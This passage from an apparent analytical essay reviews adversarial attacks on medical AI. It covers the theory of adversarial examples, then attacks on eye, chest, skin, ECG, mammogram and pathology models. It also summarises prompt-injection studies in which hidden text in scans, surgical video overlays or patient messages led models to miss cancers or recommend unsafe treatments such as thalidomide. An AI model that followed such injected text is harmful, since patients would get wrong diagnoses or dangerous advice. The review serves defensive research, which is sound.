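These two theorems cover more classifiers, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial inputs. They guarantee only that a small change leads to a different label. If the original scan is close to the true boundary between healthy and diseased scans, the altered scan may really look diseased, and a competent reader would also change the label.

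### Real images are not Gaussian

Neighbouring pixels in real images are closely related, so the images of a class are not spread evenly over all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Suppose that a pixel's neighbours determine its brightness to within a tenth of the range. The images of the class then fill about 1/10^10,000 of the space, U is at least 10^10,000, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 86. No two points in the space are more than 100 apart, so a guarantee that begins at 86 is not useful.

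*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also points out that the geometric argument fails if natural examples lie far from any class boundary. According to *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020), the theorem by Fawzi and colleagues cannot cover images that lie on a non-smooth, low-dimensional surface.

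The theorems also leave much of this weakness unexplained, because real networks are far less robust than the theorems allow. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that a change of at most 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Ordinary networks failed on a quarter of them with changes of around 0.02%, so the theorem allows for networks more than 400 times as robust. On handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. A real network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors lay at an average distance of only 1.3.

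Human vision is a further problem for any theorem that covers all classifiers, because a radiologist who labels images is also a classifier. Either small changes can fool people too, or real images do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues accept this and suggest that realistic models of natural images may have to be low-dimensional and not smooth.

Some evidence suggests that people are not entirely immune to adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments with images from two attack methods, in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance. But that is much less than being fooled as the models are, and the more plausible conclusion is that the assumptions fail.

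Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested those assumptions directly in June 2026. They shrank high-resolution photographs in steps, changing the number of pixels but keeping the content. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the possible images. Pal and colleagues had already shown that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. This alone is not enough, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

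Attacks became easier at higher resolution on every kind of network tested, even though the trend should have left more room for robust models. Ordinary training had also produced more fragile classifiers when Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by repeating each pixel. They proved that this enlargement does not change what the best possible classifier can achieve. Both results suggest that much of the problem comes from how developers build and train networks, though Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open.

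### Models that make no errors

The theorems that start from an error rate do not apply to a model that makes no errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained such a model for their spheres, using a simpler network whose decision boundary depends on 500 numbers. The network is perfect if every number falls within a known range. All 500 did when it was trained on an unlimited supply of examples. When it was trained on a million, 325 were out of range, yet the estimated error rate was about one in 10^20.

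No practical test could tell these two models apart. A maker who runs 3,000 scans and finds no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in a thousand. At that rate, half of all inputs in the Gaussian example can still lie within 3.09 units of an error. The spheres task also had a known formula for the right answer, which medical images do not have.

The theorems that do not start from an error rate still apply to an error-free model if their assumptions hold. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) discusses similar bounds, where adversarial examples exist purely because of the geometry of the problem. The same doubts about real images apply to these bounds.

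### Patterns that predict well but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look for the cause in the training data. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from an image. Let y be +1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature g(x) of an image x is useful if the average of y·g(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

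Training reinforces any feature that helps a model predict correctly, whether or not that feature is robust to small changes in the input. A faint texture that no person would notice can therefore affect the prediction as much as the outline of a lung. An attacker can change the prediction by reversing the texture, without altering the outline.

The main experiment tested whether fragile features carry information. For example, the researchers slightly altered a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

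The small alterations must have contained patterns that also help to classify normal photographs, because the new network should have learned nothing useful from meaningless noise. When the researchers chose the false labels at random, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and 10% for guessing. Traces of ordinary visible features could explain some of that accuracy. Accuracy was still 43.7% in a stricter version, in which the researchers gave each class one fixed false label so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers.

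A fragile feature may be real evidence of the disease that is invisible to a radiologist, rather than an accidental clue like the surgical ink in the skin studies. Removing every accidental clue from the training data would then not be enough to protect the model, and cropping or relabelling images would not help if nobody knows what the pattern looks like.

Fragile features are only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues note that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use them. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses isoperimetric inequalities, the same family of tools as the geometric theorems, to study image networks with random parameters. These networks have learned nothing from data, so their adversarial examples cannot come from predictive patterns in a training set.

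In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a class with at least 90% confidence. They repeated this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. The images had 3,072 dimensions, and the ones that an ordinary network accepted as, for example, cats varied in about 3,060 of them. Natural photographs of one class varied in about 10 or 20, depending on the method. Most of the images that the network accepted as cats looked like noise to a person.

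When a class fills so much of the space, almost any image is close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust had classes of about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for natural images by the same measure. The link between robustness and dimension is a correlation, and it has been formally derived only for a simplified geometric shape. The samples also began as noise, so they may describe the space around noise better than that around real photographs, although Salvatore and colleagues report that distances measured from noise and from photographs are closely related. If their explanation is right, a robust network has to learn to reject nearly everything that is not a real image, which ordinary training does not require.

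### When robustness costs accuracy

If fragile features carry real information, a model that ignores them may be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that this happens in an artificial task that is easy to restate in medical terms.

Suppose that one strong sign gives the right diagnosis for 95% of patients, and that there are also 10,000 independent weak signs, each averaging +0.03 in sick patients and −0.03 in healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1. One weak sign is almost useless by itself, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it falls on the correct side of zero for 99.9% of patients.

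An attacker who shifts every weak sign by 0.06 makes each group's weak signs look like the other group's. A model that uses the average is then wrong for 99.9% of patients. A model that uses only the strong sign is still right for 95%, because that sign is either +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 cannot reverse it. No model for this task can combine near-perfect ordinary accuracy with high accuracy under attack. If a model's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A model with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right at most 19% of the time under attack, and a model with 96% is right at most 76% of the time.

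In a hospital that nobody attacks, the robust model would give wrong results for 50 patients in a thousand instead of about one. Few hospitals would accept that many errors unless they had good reason to expect an attack.

It is less clear that real tasks work this way. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this kind of example does not produce proper adversarial examples. After the shift, the weak signs look just as they would in a patient from the other group, so a reader who could see them would have reason to change the diagnosis. This objection applies in medicine only if competent readers can see the weak signs. If radiologists judge by the strong sign alone, the altered scan is adversarial even though most of its measurable evidence has changed.

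*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" for image classification, because pictures of different classes in standard test sets are not close together. If so, an accurate and robust classifier could exist, and current training methods would be failing to find it. Ilyas and colleagues give an artificial example of this, in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while training against an attacker finds one that is accurate and robust.

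Tsipras and colleagues accept that people may seem to be a counterexample to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but reply that models are sometimes more accurate than people because they use brittle features. Medical classes may also be harder to separate than cats and trucks, since an early tumour can look much like healthy tissue. NIST describes the trade-off as inherent, which is a stronger claim than the theory justifies. Developers often observe it with current methods, but nobody has proved that it must occur for chest X-rays or skin photographs.

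### Errors that are hard to find, and robust models that are too

The geometric theorems show that errors exist but not how to find them. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Shafahi and colleagues mention this difficulty as one reason a model could be safe in practice despite having adversarial examples.

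The difficulty of reliably finding the nearest error offers little protection for present models, because an attacker can use other errors and methods that sometimes fail. In the sphere experiment, a standard gradient search found errors that 20 million random tests had missed. Goodfellow and colleagues found errors by taking a single step along the signs of the gradient. Attackers who cannot see the gradient have a harder task, but they can make it easier by finding errors on another model that transfer to the target.

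Goodfellow and colleagues point out that deep networks can in principle represent functions that resist small changes, but ordinary training isn't designed to find them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes cases in which a robust classifier exists and could be identified with enough data, but a broad class of learning algorithms cannot find it efficiently. It treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, and probably not a full explanation of adversarial examples in practice.

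Shafahi and colleagues argue that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of change. They add that nobody can know the exact distribution of real images, so nobody can calculate the limit for a particular set of scans. This supports the claim that no defence can be shown to work completely, but not the claim that no defence could ever work, which would need a theorem whose assumptions real scans satisfy. The theory also helps explain the record of past defences, since most developers trained their models for average accuracy and added defences without removing the underlying causes.

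Premise 2 concerns only present models. The theory gives several independent reasons to accept it for models that read large images, but much less reason to accept it for a device with a few numerical inputs. With the two-measurement model, for example, an engineer can read each patient's distance from the decision boundary off a graph.

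## Experiments on medical images and heart recordings

In most medical tests of premise 2, researchers train a model on scans or recordings, alter the test files, and count how often the model's answer becomes wrong. The premise also requires that the altered data look acceptable to a competent reader, and how well researchers checked this varies a lot between studies.

### Eye, chest and skin images

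In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) attacked three classifiers they had trained on public data. One was built to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one melanoma in close-up skin photographs. All three started from the same standard network, already trained to classify everyday photographs.

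The researchers tried two kinds of change. The first altered every pixel slightly and was computed separately for each image. The second was a clearly visible patch, designed to work on any image and in any position. They used the classifier's own gradient to make the white-box versions, and for the black-box versions they trained a second model, built the attack against it, and transferred the attack to the classifier. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

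| Images submitted | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Faint change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Faint change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Designed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Designed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

A classifier with two possible answers would be right about half the time by guessing, so an accuracy of 0% means the attacker reversed every correct answer. The last row is a control that used patches taken from real medical images. These did far less damage than designed patches of the same size, so the designed patches did not work merely by covering something important.

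The black-box results are less impressive than they look, because the substitute model had the same architecture as its target, which an outsider might not know. The evidence that the faint changes were invisible is also weak, because it is only the researchers' own impression. A radiologist would certainly notice the patch, so it matters mainly where nobody looks at the image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix such a patch to a camera lens, but they did not test this.

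Finlayson and several co-authors published their warning in *Science* in 2019. By then, other groups had begun to test whether the problem extended beyond images.

### Heart recordings that stay smooth

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that had won a 2017 competition to classify single-lead recordings, the kind that some smartwatches make. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020. The public data set held 8,528 recordings of between 9 seconds and about a minute. The network, which was 88% accurate, classified each recording as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise.

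The usual image attack raises or lowers each input value by a fixed amount. On a heart trace, this leaves small square steps that no heart produces. One remedy is to average the change at each moment with the changes around it. If the changes at five successive moments are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, a three-point average turns them into 0, 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 0. But if an attacker smooths a change only after finding one that works, the smoothed version may no longer work.

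Han and colleagues built the smoothing into the search instead. If x is the original trace, θ the raw change and S the smoothing step, the altered trace is

x′ = x + S(θ).

This was a white-box attack, meaning that it used knowledge of the network's internals, and it altered the digital heart recording. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the changes to increase the network's error on the altered recording. Before adding the changes to the recording, they smoothed them by combining several weighted averages of different widths, in which nearby moments counted most. The search therefore considered only smooth changes.

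The attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly. For recordings showing atrial fibrillation, the researchers aimed for a "normal" result, the more dangerous mistake because untreated fibrillation can lead to a stroke.

Two specialists then compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs belonged to the same class. In a separate test, they identified the original in each pair 95% of the time for the usual attack but only 62% for the smooth one, where guessing would give 50%. The specialists could therefore sometimes detect the smooth changes, but the changes rarely altered their diagnosis, which is what the definition of an adversarial input depends on.

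*ECGadv* (2019) describes a similar test with three cardiologists, who gave every altered trace the same label as its original and attributed the small irregularities to instrument noise. The labels probably stayed the same because cardiologists judge rhythm mainly by the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys. Han and colleagues make the same point about their own results, and suggest that networks that relied on such coarse features would be harder to fool.

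Han and colleagues added random noise to altered recordings that had fooled the model, then smoothed them again. This produced new adversarial versions for 87.6% of the recordings, so the original ones were not rare accidents. This matters for premise 2 because a maker who corrected the model for one bad trace would leave many similar traces that could still fool it.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

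In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) changed the evidence of disease in the images, whereas the attacks on ECGs had left it in place. They used generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from real ones. One generator inserted cancerous-looking tissue into normal mammograms, and a second generator removed it from mammograms of women with cancer. The images came from 1,284 women at one medical centre.

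The team's own cancer classifier correctly identified 44 of the 74 cancer images in the test set. After the generator removed the cancer from those 44 images, the classifier labeled 42 of them negative. It also correctly classified 319 of the 364 normal images, but labeled 209 of these positive after the generator added cancer. Overall, the alterations reversed 69.1% of the classifier's correct answers.

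Five breast radiologists then tried to tell real mammograms from altered ones. They identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Years of experience did not predict who did well. The researchers then showed them 100 altered images beside the originals, with the differences marked in a third image, and repeated the test with new cases. Two radiologists improved, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced got worse, falling from 44% to 27%.

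Whether these mammograms count as adversarial inputs depends on whether the radiologists saw cancer in them, which they did not have to say. Zhou and colleagues measured the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random cancer image above a random normal one. The AUC was 0.82 on the real images and 0.94 on the altered ones, counting images with inserted cancer as positive and images with cancer removed as negative. The classifier's scores thus matched the visible content of the altered images better than they matched the truth about the real ones, which looks more like a model responding to false evidence than one making an error.

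CT-GAN is a clearer case of forgery. Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues presented this method in 2019 and used it to add and remove signs of lung cancer in CT scans. The altered scans misled radiologists as well as software. The experiment is strong evidence that hospitals need to protect scans from tampering, but it adds little support for premise 2.

Zhou and colleagues argue that forgery is also harder to catch than faint noise, because if noise makes software report cancer in a visibly normal mammogram, the radiologist who opens it will see that the result does not match the image. This is a good argument where a radiologist reads every image promptly and independently, but it is weaker for triage software and fails where no one looks at the images.

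### Pathology slides and the size of the change

Pathologists examine slides of thin, stained tissue under a microscope. A scanner can turn each slide into a very large image, which software cuts into small tiles for a model to classify. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of network on such tiles. A convolutional network builds up its result from small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer splits the tile into patches and can relate distant patches from the start.

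A convolutional network and a transformer both learned to distinguish three types of kidney cancer from the slides of 897 patients, and did equally well on 249 patients from another hospital, with an AUC of 0.96. The researchers then made white-box attacks at three strengths. The convolutional network's AUC fell to 0.92, 0.75 and 0.43, while the transformer's fell only to 0.94, 0.91 and 0.83. The researchers concluded that makers of pathology software should prefer transformers.

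That conclusion depends heavily on how small the changes were. The strongest of the three appears to have moved each pixel by at most 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step in an ordinary image file with 256 brightness levels is about 0.004, so if the altered tile were saved in such a file, rounding would erase the change. An attacker would have to make the change after the software had opened and processed the slide.

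Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues also tried a much larger change, of 0.1, which altered the answer on 64% of tiles for the convolutional network and 61% for the transformer. This removed nearly all of the transformer's advantage. They considered this size less relevant in practice because it was close to what a person could see. Their estimate of the visible threshold, 0.13 to 0.19 depending on the network attacked, came from one doctor looking at altered versions of three tiles. An attacker needs to stay below the threshold only if someone inspects the tiles.

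In June 2026, Wang, Yang and colleagues reported attacks on seven pathology foundation models, all vision transformers, in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*. A pathology foundation model learns from a huge collection of slide images and turns any new image into a list of numbers that summarises it. Developers can then train a small classifier on those numbers for their own task. This saves effort, but many products may come to share the weaknesses of one model.

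Earlier attacks mostly computed a new change for each image. Wang and colleagues instead made one fixed pattern of faint noise and added it to every tile. They designed the pattern to make a foundation model's summary of an altered tile differ as much as possible from its summary of the original, without aiming for any particular wrong diagnosis. Making the pattern took about 13 minutes and 900 tiles.

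The researchers tested the pattern on tiles from 50 other patients, which a classifier had to sort into nine kinds of tissue. With the foundation model used to make the pattern, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 12.3%, little better than guessing. With two models whose parameters the attack did not use, accuracy fell from 97.2% to 25.5% (Virchow2) and from 96.4% to 48.7% (Prov-GigaPath). Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. The pattern also worked on tissue collections that were not used to design it, and on two convolutional networks.

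These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the pattern could change a pixel roughly fifty times as much as the strongest of the three changes that the transformer had largely withstood. The limit was 20 brightness levels, presumably out of 256, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues describe the altered tiles as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they did not run a reader study, and they mention clear visual changes in one of the other collections.

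The attack had a smaller effect on whole slides. It lowered the overall accuracy of SlideChat, a research assistant that answers questions about a complete slide, from 54.2% to 49.1%, even though the researchers had made a new pattern specifically for its image-reading component. The drop shows, as they argue, that errors in tiles carry through to the final answer. Some questions were affected much more. Accuracy on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

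None of these experiments used a radiology foundation model, such as the one behind Harrison.ai's draft reports. The attack relies partly on features that pathology models share, including the weight they give to cell nuclei, so it may not work on chest X-rays.

### Models for portable microscopes

A portable microscope that screens blood for malaria in a remote clinic has little memory, so developers compress its model by storing the parameters as small whole numbers. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested whether this rounding also makes a model harder to attack, using 27,558 images of blood cells, half of them infected. Compression reduced a vision transformer called Swin-Tiny from 110 to 28 megabytes and left its accuracy at about 98%.

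The compressed transformer was right 68% of the time under an attack that takes a single step along the gradient, compared with 15% for the original. But an attack that takes many smaller steps, correcting its direction each time, reduced the accuracy of both the compressed transformer and a smaller convolutional network to 0%. A manufacturer that ran only the single-step test would therefore have overestimated how well compression protects the model.

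Hasan and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which the slopes an attacker needs are obscured but the model's errors remain. However, the attack as they describe it used the gradient of the uncompressed model, which rounding could not have flattened. A simpler explanation is that the more refined changes transferred well between the two versions and the crude single-step ones did not. On either explanation, an attacker who has the original model doesn't need the compressed copy to craft an attack.

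The transformer did much better against an attack built on the convolutional network. The compressed version kept 81% accuracy even when the allowed change was more than three times the size that had reduced the convolutional network to 0%. By contrast, a pattern made on one pathology foundation model badly damaged the performance of others. Wang and colleagues had designed that pattern to transfer, whereas Hasan and colleagues used a standard attack built on a quite different network. One failed black-box attack is therefore weak evidence that a device is safe from an attacker who tries harder or finds a better substitute model.

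### Models that combine images and text

Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested whether a second kind of input protects a model from adversarial inputs. They combined an image network with a language model in three ways and trained the combined models to label chest examinations as normal or abnormal. Each of the 3,999 cases included a frontal X-ray, a side X-ray and text. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms.

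Without an attack, the three combined models scored between 92 and 95. A small white-box change to the X-rays reduced the image network's score to 0 when it was used alone, but two of the combined models still scored above 90. The third, which added the outputs of the two parts, dropped to 15. When the researchers also replaced some of the words with synonyms, the combined models' scores fell to 13, 31 and 1.

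Mozhegova and colleagues conclude that combining inputs makes models more robust, but the text they used included the radiologist's findings and overall impression of the same X-rays. A model given the words "no acute disease" hardly needs the image, which would explain why altering the image made little difference. The version that best withstood changes to the X-rays was also the one most affected by synonyms alone, with a score of 33, which suggests that it relied mainly on the text. A device that has to interpret an image before any radiologist has seen it would not have these findings.

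The synonym attack produced ungrammatical phrases such as "the lungs are authorize", apparently by treating "clear" as a verb. Any doctor would notice the error, and many would still work out the meaning, but the researchers did not ask any doctors. These attacks altered the evidence in the text and did not use hidden instructions.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Several papers describe medical AI as unusually vulnerable to adversarial inputs, though often in different senses. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2018 that medicine was unusually exposed for several reasons. Hospitals take images from standard positions, so an attacker does not have to allow for changing angles and light, as someone attacking a self-driving car would. Developers also tend to adapt the same few published networks, which makes it easier to find a substitute model on which to develop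 an attack. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so an altered result may not look suspicious.

These are sensible reasons to think that an attack would be easier to carry out or harder to notice. They do not show that a smaller change to the input is enough to make a medical model err than a model for photographs, and Finlayson and colleagues did not measure this.

Other explanations concern the images or the networks. Hasan and colleagues cite reviews that attribute the vulnerability to standardised scans, similar backgrounds and a shortage of labelled examples. Mozhegova and colleagues mention the complexity of medical images and the use of networks with more parameters than the task needs. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that a larger convolutional network was often more vulnerable than a smaller one, and cite *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based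 Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) for the same observation. But the transformer they tested was also large, and it withstood small changes better than either convolutional network, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

A fair comparison would use the same network, the same number of classes and similar accuracy on unaltered images, and would measure the smallest change that causes an error. Accuracy under a strong white-box attack is a poor measure because it is often 0% for both kinds of image, which makes it impossible to tell which kind is easier to attack.

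A device maker may learn more about a model's vulnerability from the difficulty of its task than from the fact that its images are medical. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues repeated their experiment with two types of stomach cancer, using the same kind of convolutional network and the same attack strengths. This task was harder, and the network's AUC on unaltered slides was only 0.78. At the middle attack strength, its AUC fell to 0.03, compared with 0.75 for the kidney-cancer network. This fits Ford and colleagues' finding that, for photographs, models that made more errors on noisy images also had errors closer to the original image.

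### From altered files to working devices

None of these attacks targeted a device on the market. Wang and colleagues argue from their black-box results that even proprietary, regulated products are at risk, a reasonable concern that they did not test. A commercial device may crop and rescale images in ways its maker keeps secret, combine several models, or report only a yes or no. These features would make an attack take more work but would not by themselves remove the model's errors. Some products probably also use networks similar to those researchers have attacked.

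Nearly all the experiments also gave the attacker digital access to the data. In some, the attacker altered the data after all the preparation steps, just before it entered the model. Someone who tampers with a file in a hospital archive acts before those steps, so the device's resizing or filtering may weaken the change. An attacker can allow for these steps, as Han and colleagues allowed for smoothing, but only if they know what the steps are.

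Getting an attack to work through a real sensor is even harder. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built a signal generator that added short electrical pulses to the readings of an ECG sensor. They targeted a network that classified each heartbeat separately, aiming to make it report an abnormal beat.

Because the attacker could not see a heartbeat in advance or time a pulse precisely, the researchers searched for one pulse that worked on average across many heartbeats and at many positions within each. The search penalised frequencies that the ECG's noise filter would remove. The researchers also limited the pulse's height, because a tall pulse could make the software count an extra heartbeat.

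In simulation, the pulse succeeded up to 65.4% of the time. With the hardware, it succeeded only 3 to 5 times in 40 attempts over two minutes, or about a tenth of the time. Ono and colleagues still regard the attack as feasible, and a few false beats might matter if a single one could trigger a device's alarm. But the gap between the two results shows how much a digital experiment can overstate the danger from someone who can reach only the sensor.

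Optical attacks have had less physical testing in this group of studies. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could etch their noise pattern into the glass of a microscope slide, but they only added it to digital tiles, in the same position each time. On a real slide, the pattern would have to still work at the scanner's focus and line up with wherever the software cut the tiles. Hasan and colleagues did not test physical marks on blood smears, and they simulated the portable hardware on an ordinary processor.

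The earlier study of surgical ink comes closer to real conditions than any of these optical experiments. It used real ink on real skin, and the ink more than tripled the false alarms from a classifier already on the market. Nobody had chosen the shape or position of the ink to mislead the software, so a deliberate mark might have a larger effect.

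## Language models that cannot separate instructions from data

To fool an image classifier, an attacker usually has to work out which pixel values to change. A device built on a language model can also give a wrong result because of an ordinary sentence in a chart or on a scan. For these devices, the main evidence for premise 2 is prompt injection, such as the sentence hidden in a referral letter.

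### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a radiologist asks report-drafting software whether a lung nodule has grown. The software works from the maker's instructions for writing reports, the radiologist's question, and, from the patient's record, a referral letter written by someone outside the hospital.

The software joins the three pieces into one sequence of tokens, usually with markers that show where each piece begins. The model converts every token, including the markers, into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates each list by mixing in numbers from earlier tokens. An earlier token's contribution depends on its content and position, and on the model's parameters.

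The software never sorts the tokens into commands and content. A sentence in the letter affects the next word of the draft through the same arithmetic as the maker's instructions. Developers train models to prioritize text that follows the maker's marker, and this usually works. But this prioritization is a learned tendency, like a classifier's response to a shadow on an X-ray, and it can fail on inputs unlike the training examples.

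The maker can't have the model ignore the letter, because the letter gives the reason for the scan. The letter has to influence the draft without changing the task, but the model has only one mechanism for both kinds of influence.

### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Web developers had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a clinic's website asks for a surname and pastes it into a command that looks up that person's appointments. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name may be able to make the database run it and return every patient's appointments, an attack called SQL injection.

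The remedy is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the surname, and the database interprets the command before it fills the slot. Anything put in the slot can then only be a value to look up. If someone types a command there, the database searches for a patient whose surname matches that text and finds no one.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current language models have no equivalent of the slot that keeps data separate from instructions in a database query. Developers can mark which text is data, or train models to prefer instructions from the right source, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Blocking known attack phrases is weaker still, because attackers can reword them in endless ways.

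David C therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for such a model.

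*Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026), a study of AI agents in healthcare, points out that prompt injection can follow from older attacks such as data tampering and SQL injection. An intruder who can write to a hospital database can leave text there for a language model to read later.

The lack of an enforced boundary doesn't tell us how often an attack will work. That takes experiments.

### Hidden text in scans and surgical video

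Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested four general-purpose models that accept images as well as text. They used images from 18 patients with confirmed and clearly visible cancers, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they injected text telling the model to report a healthy organ. They put this text in the written prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The text in the images was prominent, faint or tiny.

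| Model | Cancers missed without injection | Cancers missed with injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text worked about as well as prominent text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but was much less effective on the two Claude models. Having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation did not solve the problem for any model. Instructing the model to behave ethically helped only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 65% to 28%.

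None of these models was close to usable as a cancer detector, because even the best missed 17% of obvious lesions without an attack. Every image contained cancer, so the study could test whether attacks hid disease but could not measure false alarms.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested the effect of false text placed in the written prompt or on screen in the video. They gave four models 100 short video clips and eight kinds of task, such as spotting a polyp or a surgical needle. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80% accuracy before any attack. Its accuracy fell to 45% when the false text was in the prompt and to 50% when it was on screen throughout the clip, but stayed above 70% when the text appeared only briefly, at the start or the end. The other three models were right at most 24% of the time when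 the text was on screen throughout.

One part of the study used ten clips with bleeding and ten without. On the clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL correctly reported none in 70% of its answers, but in only 3% once an overlay claimed there was bleeding. On the clips with bleeding, false text lowered o4-mini's accuracy from 80% to 50%, and the drop was just as large when the text looked like routine device information. Operating staff might well overlook such text because they expect to see device information on the screen.

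Zhang and colleagues also had the models assess the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before giving a verdict. The injected text made these intermediate answers less accurate too. The researchers take this as a sign that the text disrupts the model's perception and does not merely override its conclusion. The result doesn't establish that, because the model also generates the intermediate answers with the overlay in view and may have written them to fit it.

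### Unsafe advice to patients

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) report the highest success rate in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*). They wrote 12 clinical scenarios as six-turn conversations between a patient and a chatbot, and inserted text promoting an unsuitable treatment into the patient's third message. They ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the added text.

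The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did so in every attacked conversation, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the unsafe advice was still present two turns later.

Some of the added text cited invented guidelines or research. A doctor might also believe fake evidence that red ginseng helps with diabetes, so that text is closer to a forgery. But no competent doctor would accept a fake guideline that recommends thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, because the drug is well known to cause birth defects. Two of the three models accepted that guideline in every run, while Claude 3 Haiku refused it each time.

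Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of several larger models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the unsafe advice all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it four times. The attack could therefore work on the leading models of late 2025, but five trials per model are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. A model that gave unsafe advice only 55% of the time would still do so in all five trials about 5% of the time.

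In this second experiment, malicious code in the patient's web browser altered the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could change the answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model. The injected text also arrived inside the patient's own message, where a chatbot is supposed to find requests, so it is probably harder to resist than the same text in a retrieved document.

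### What researchers did to Doctronic

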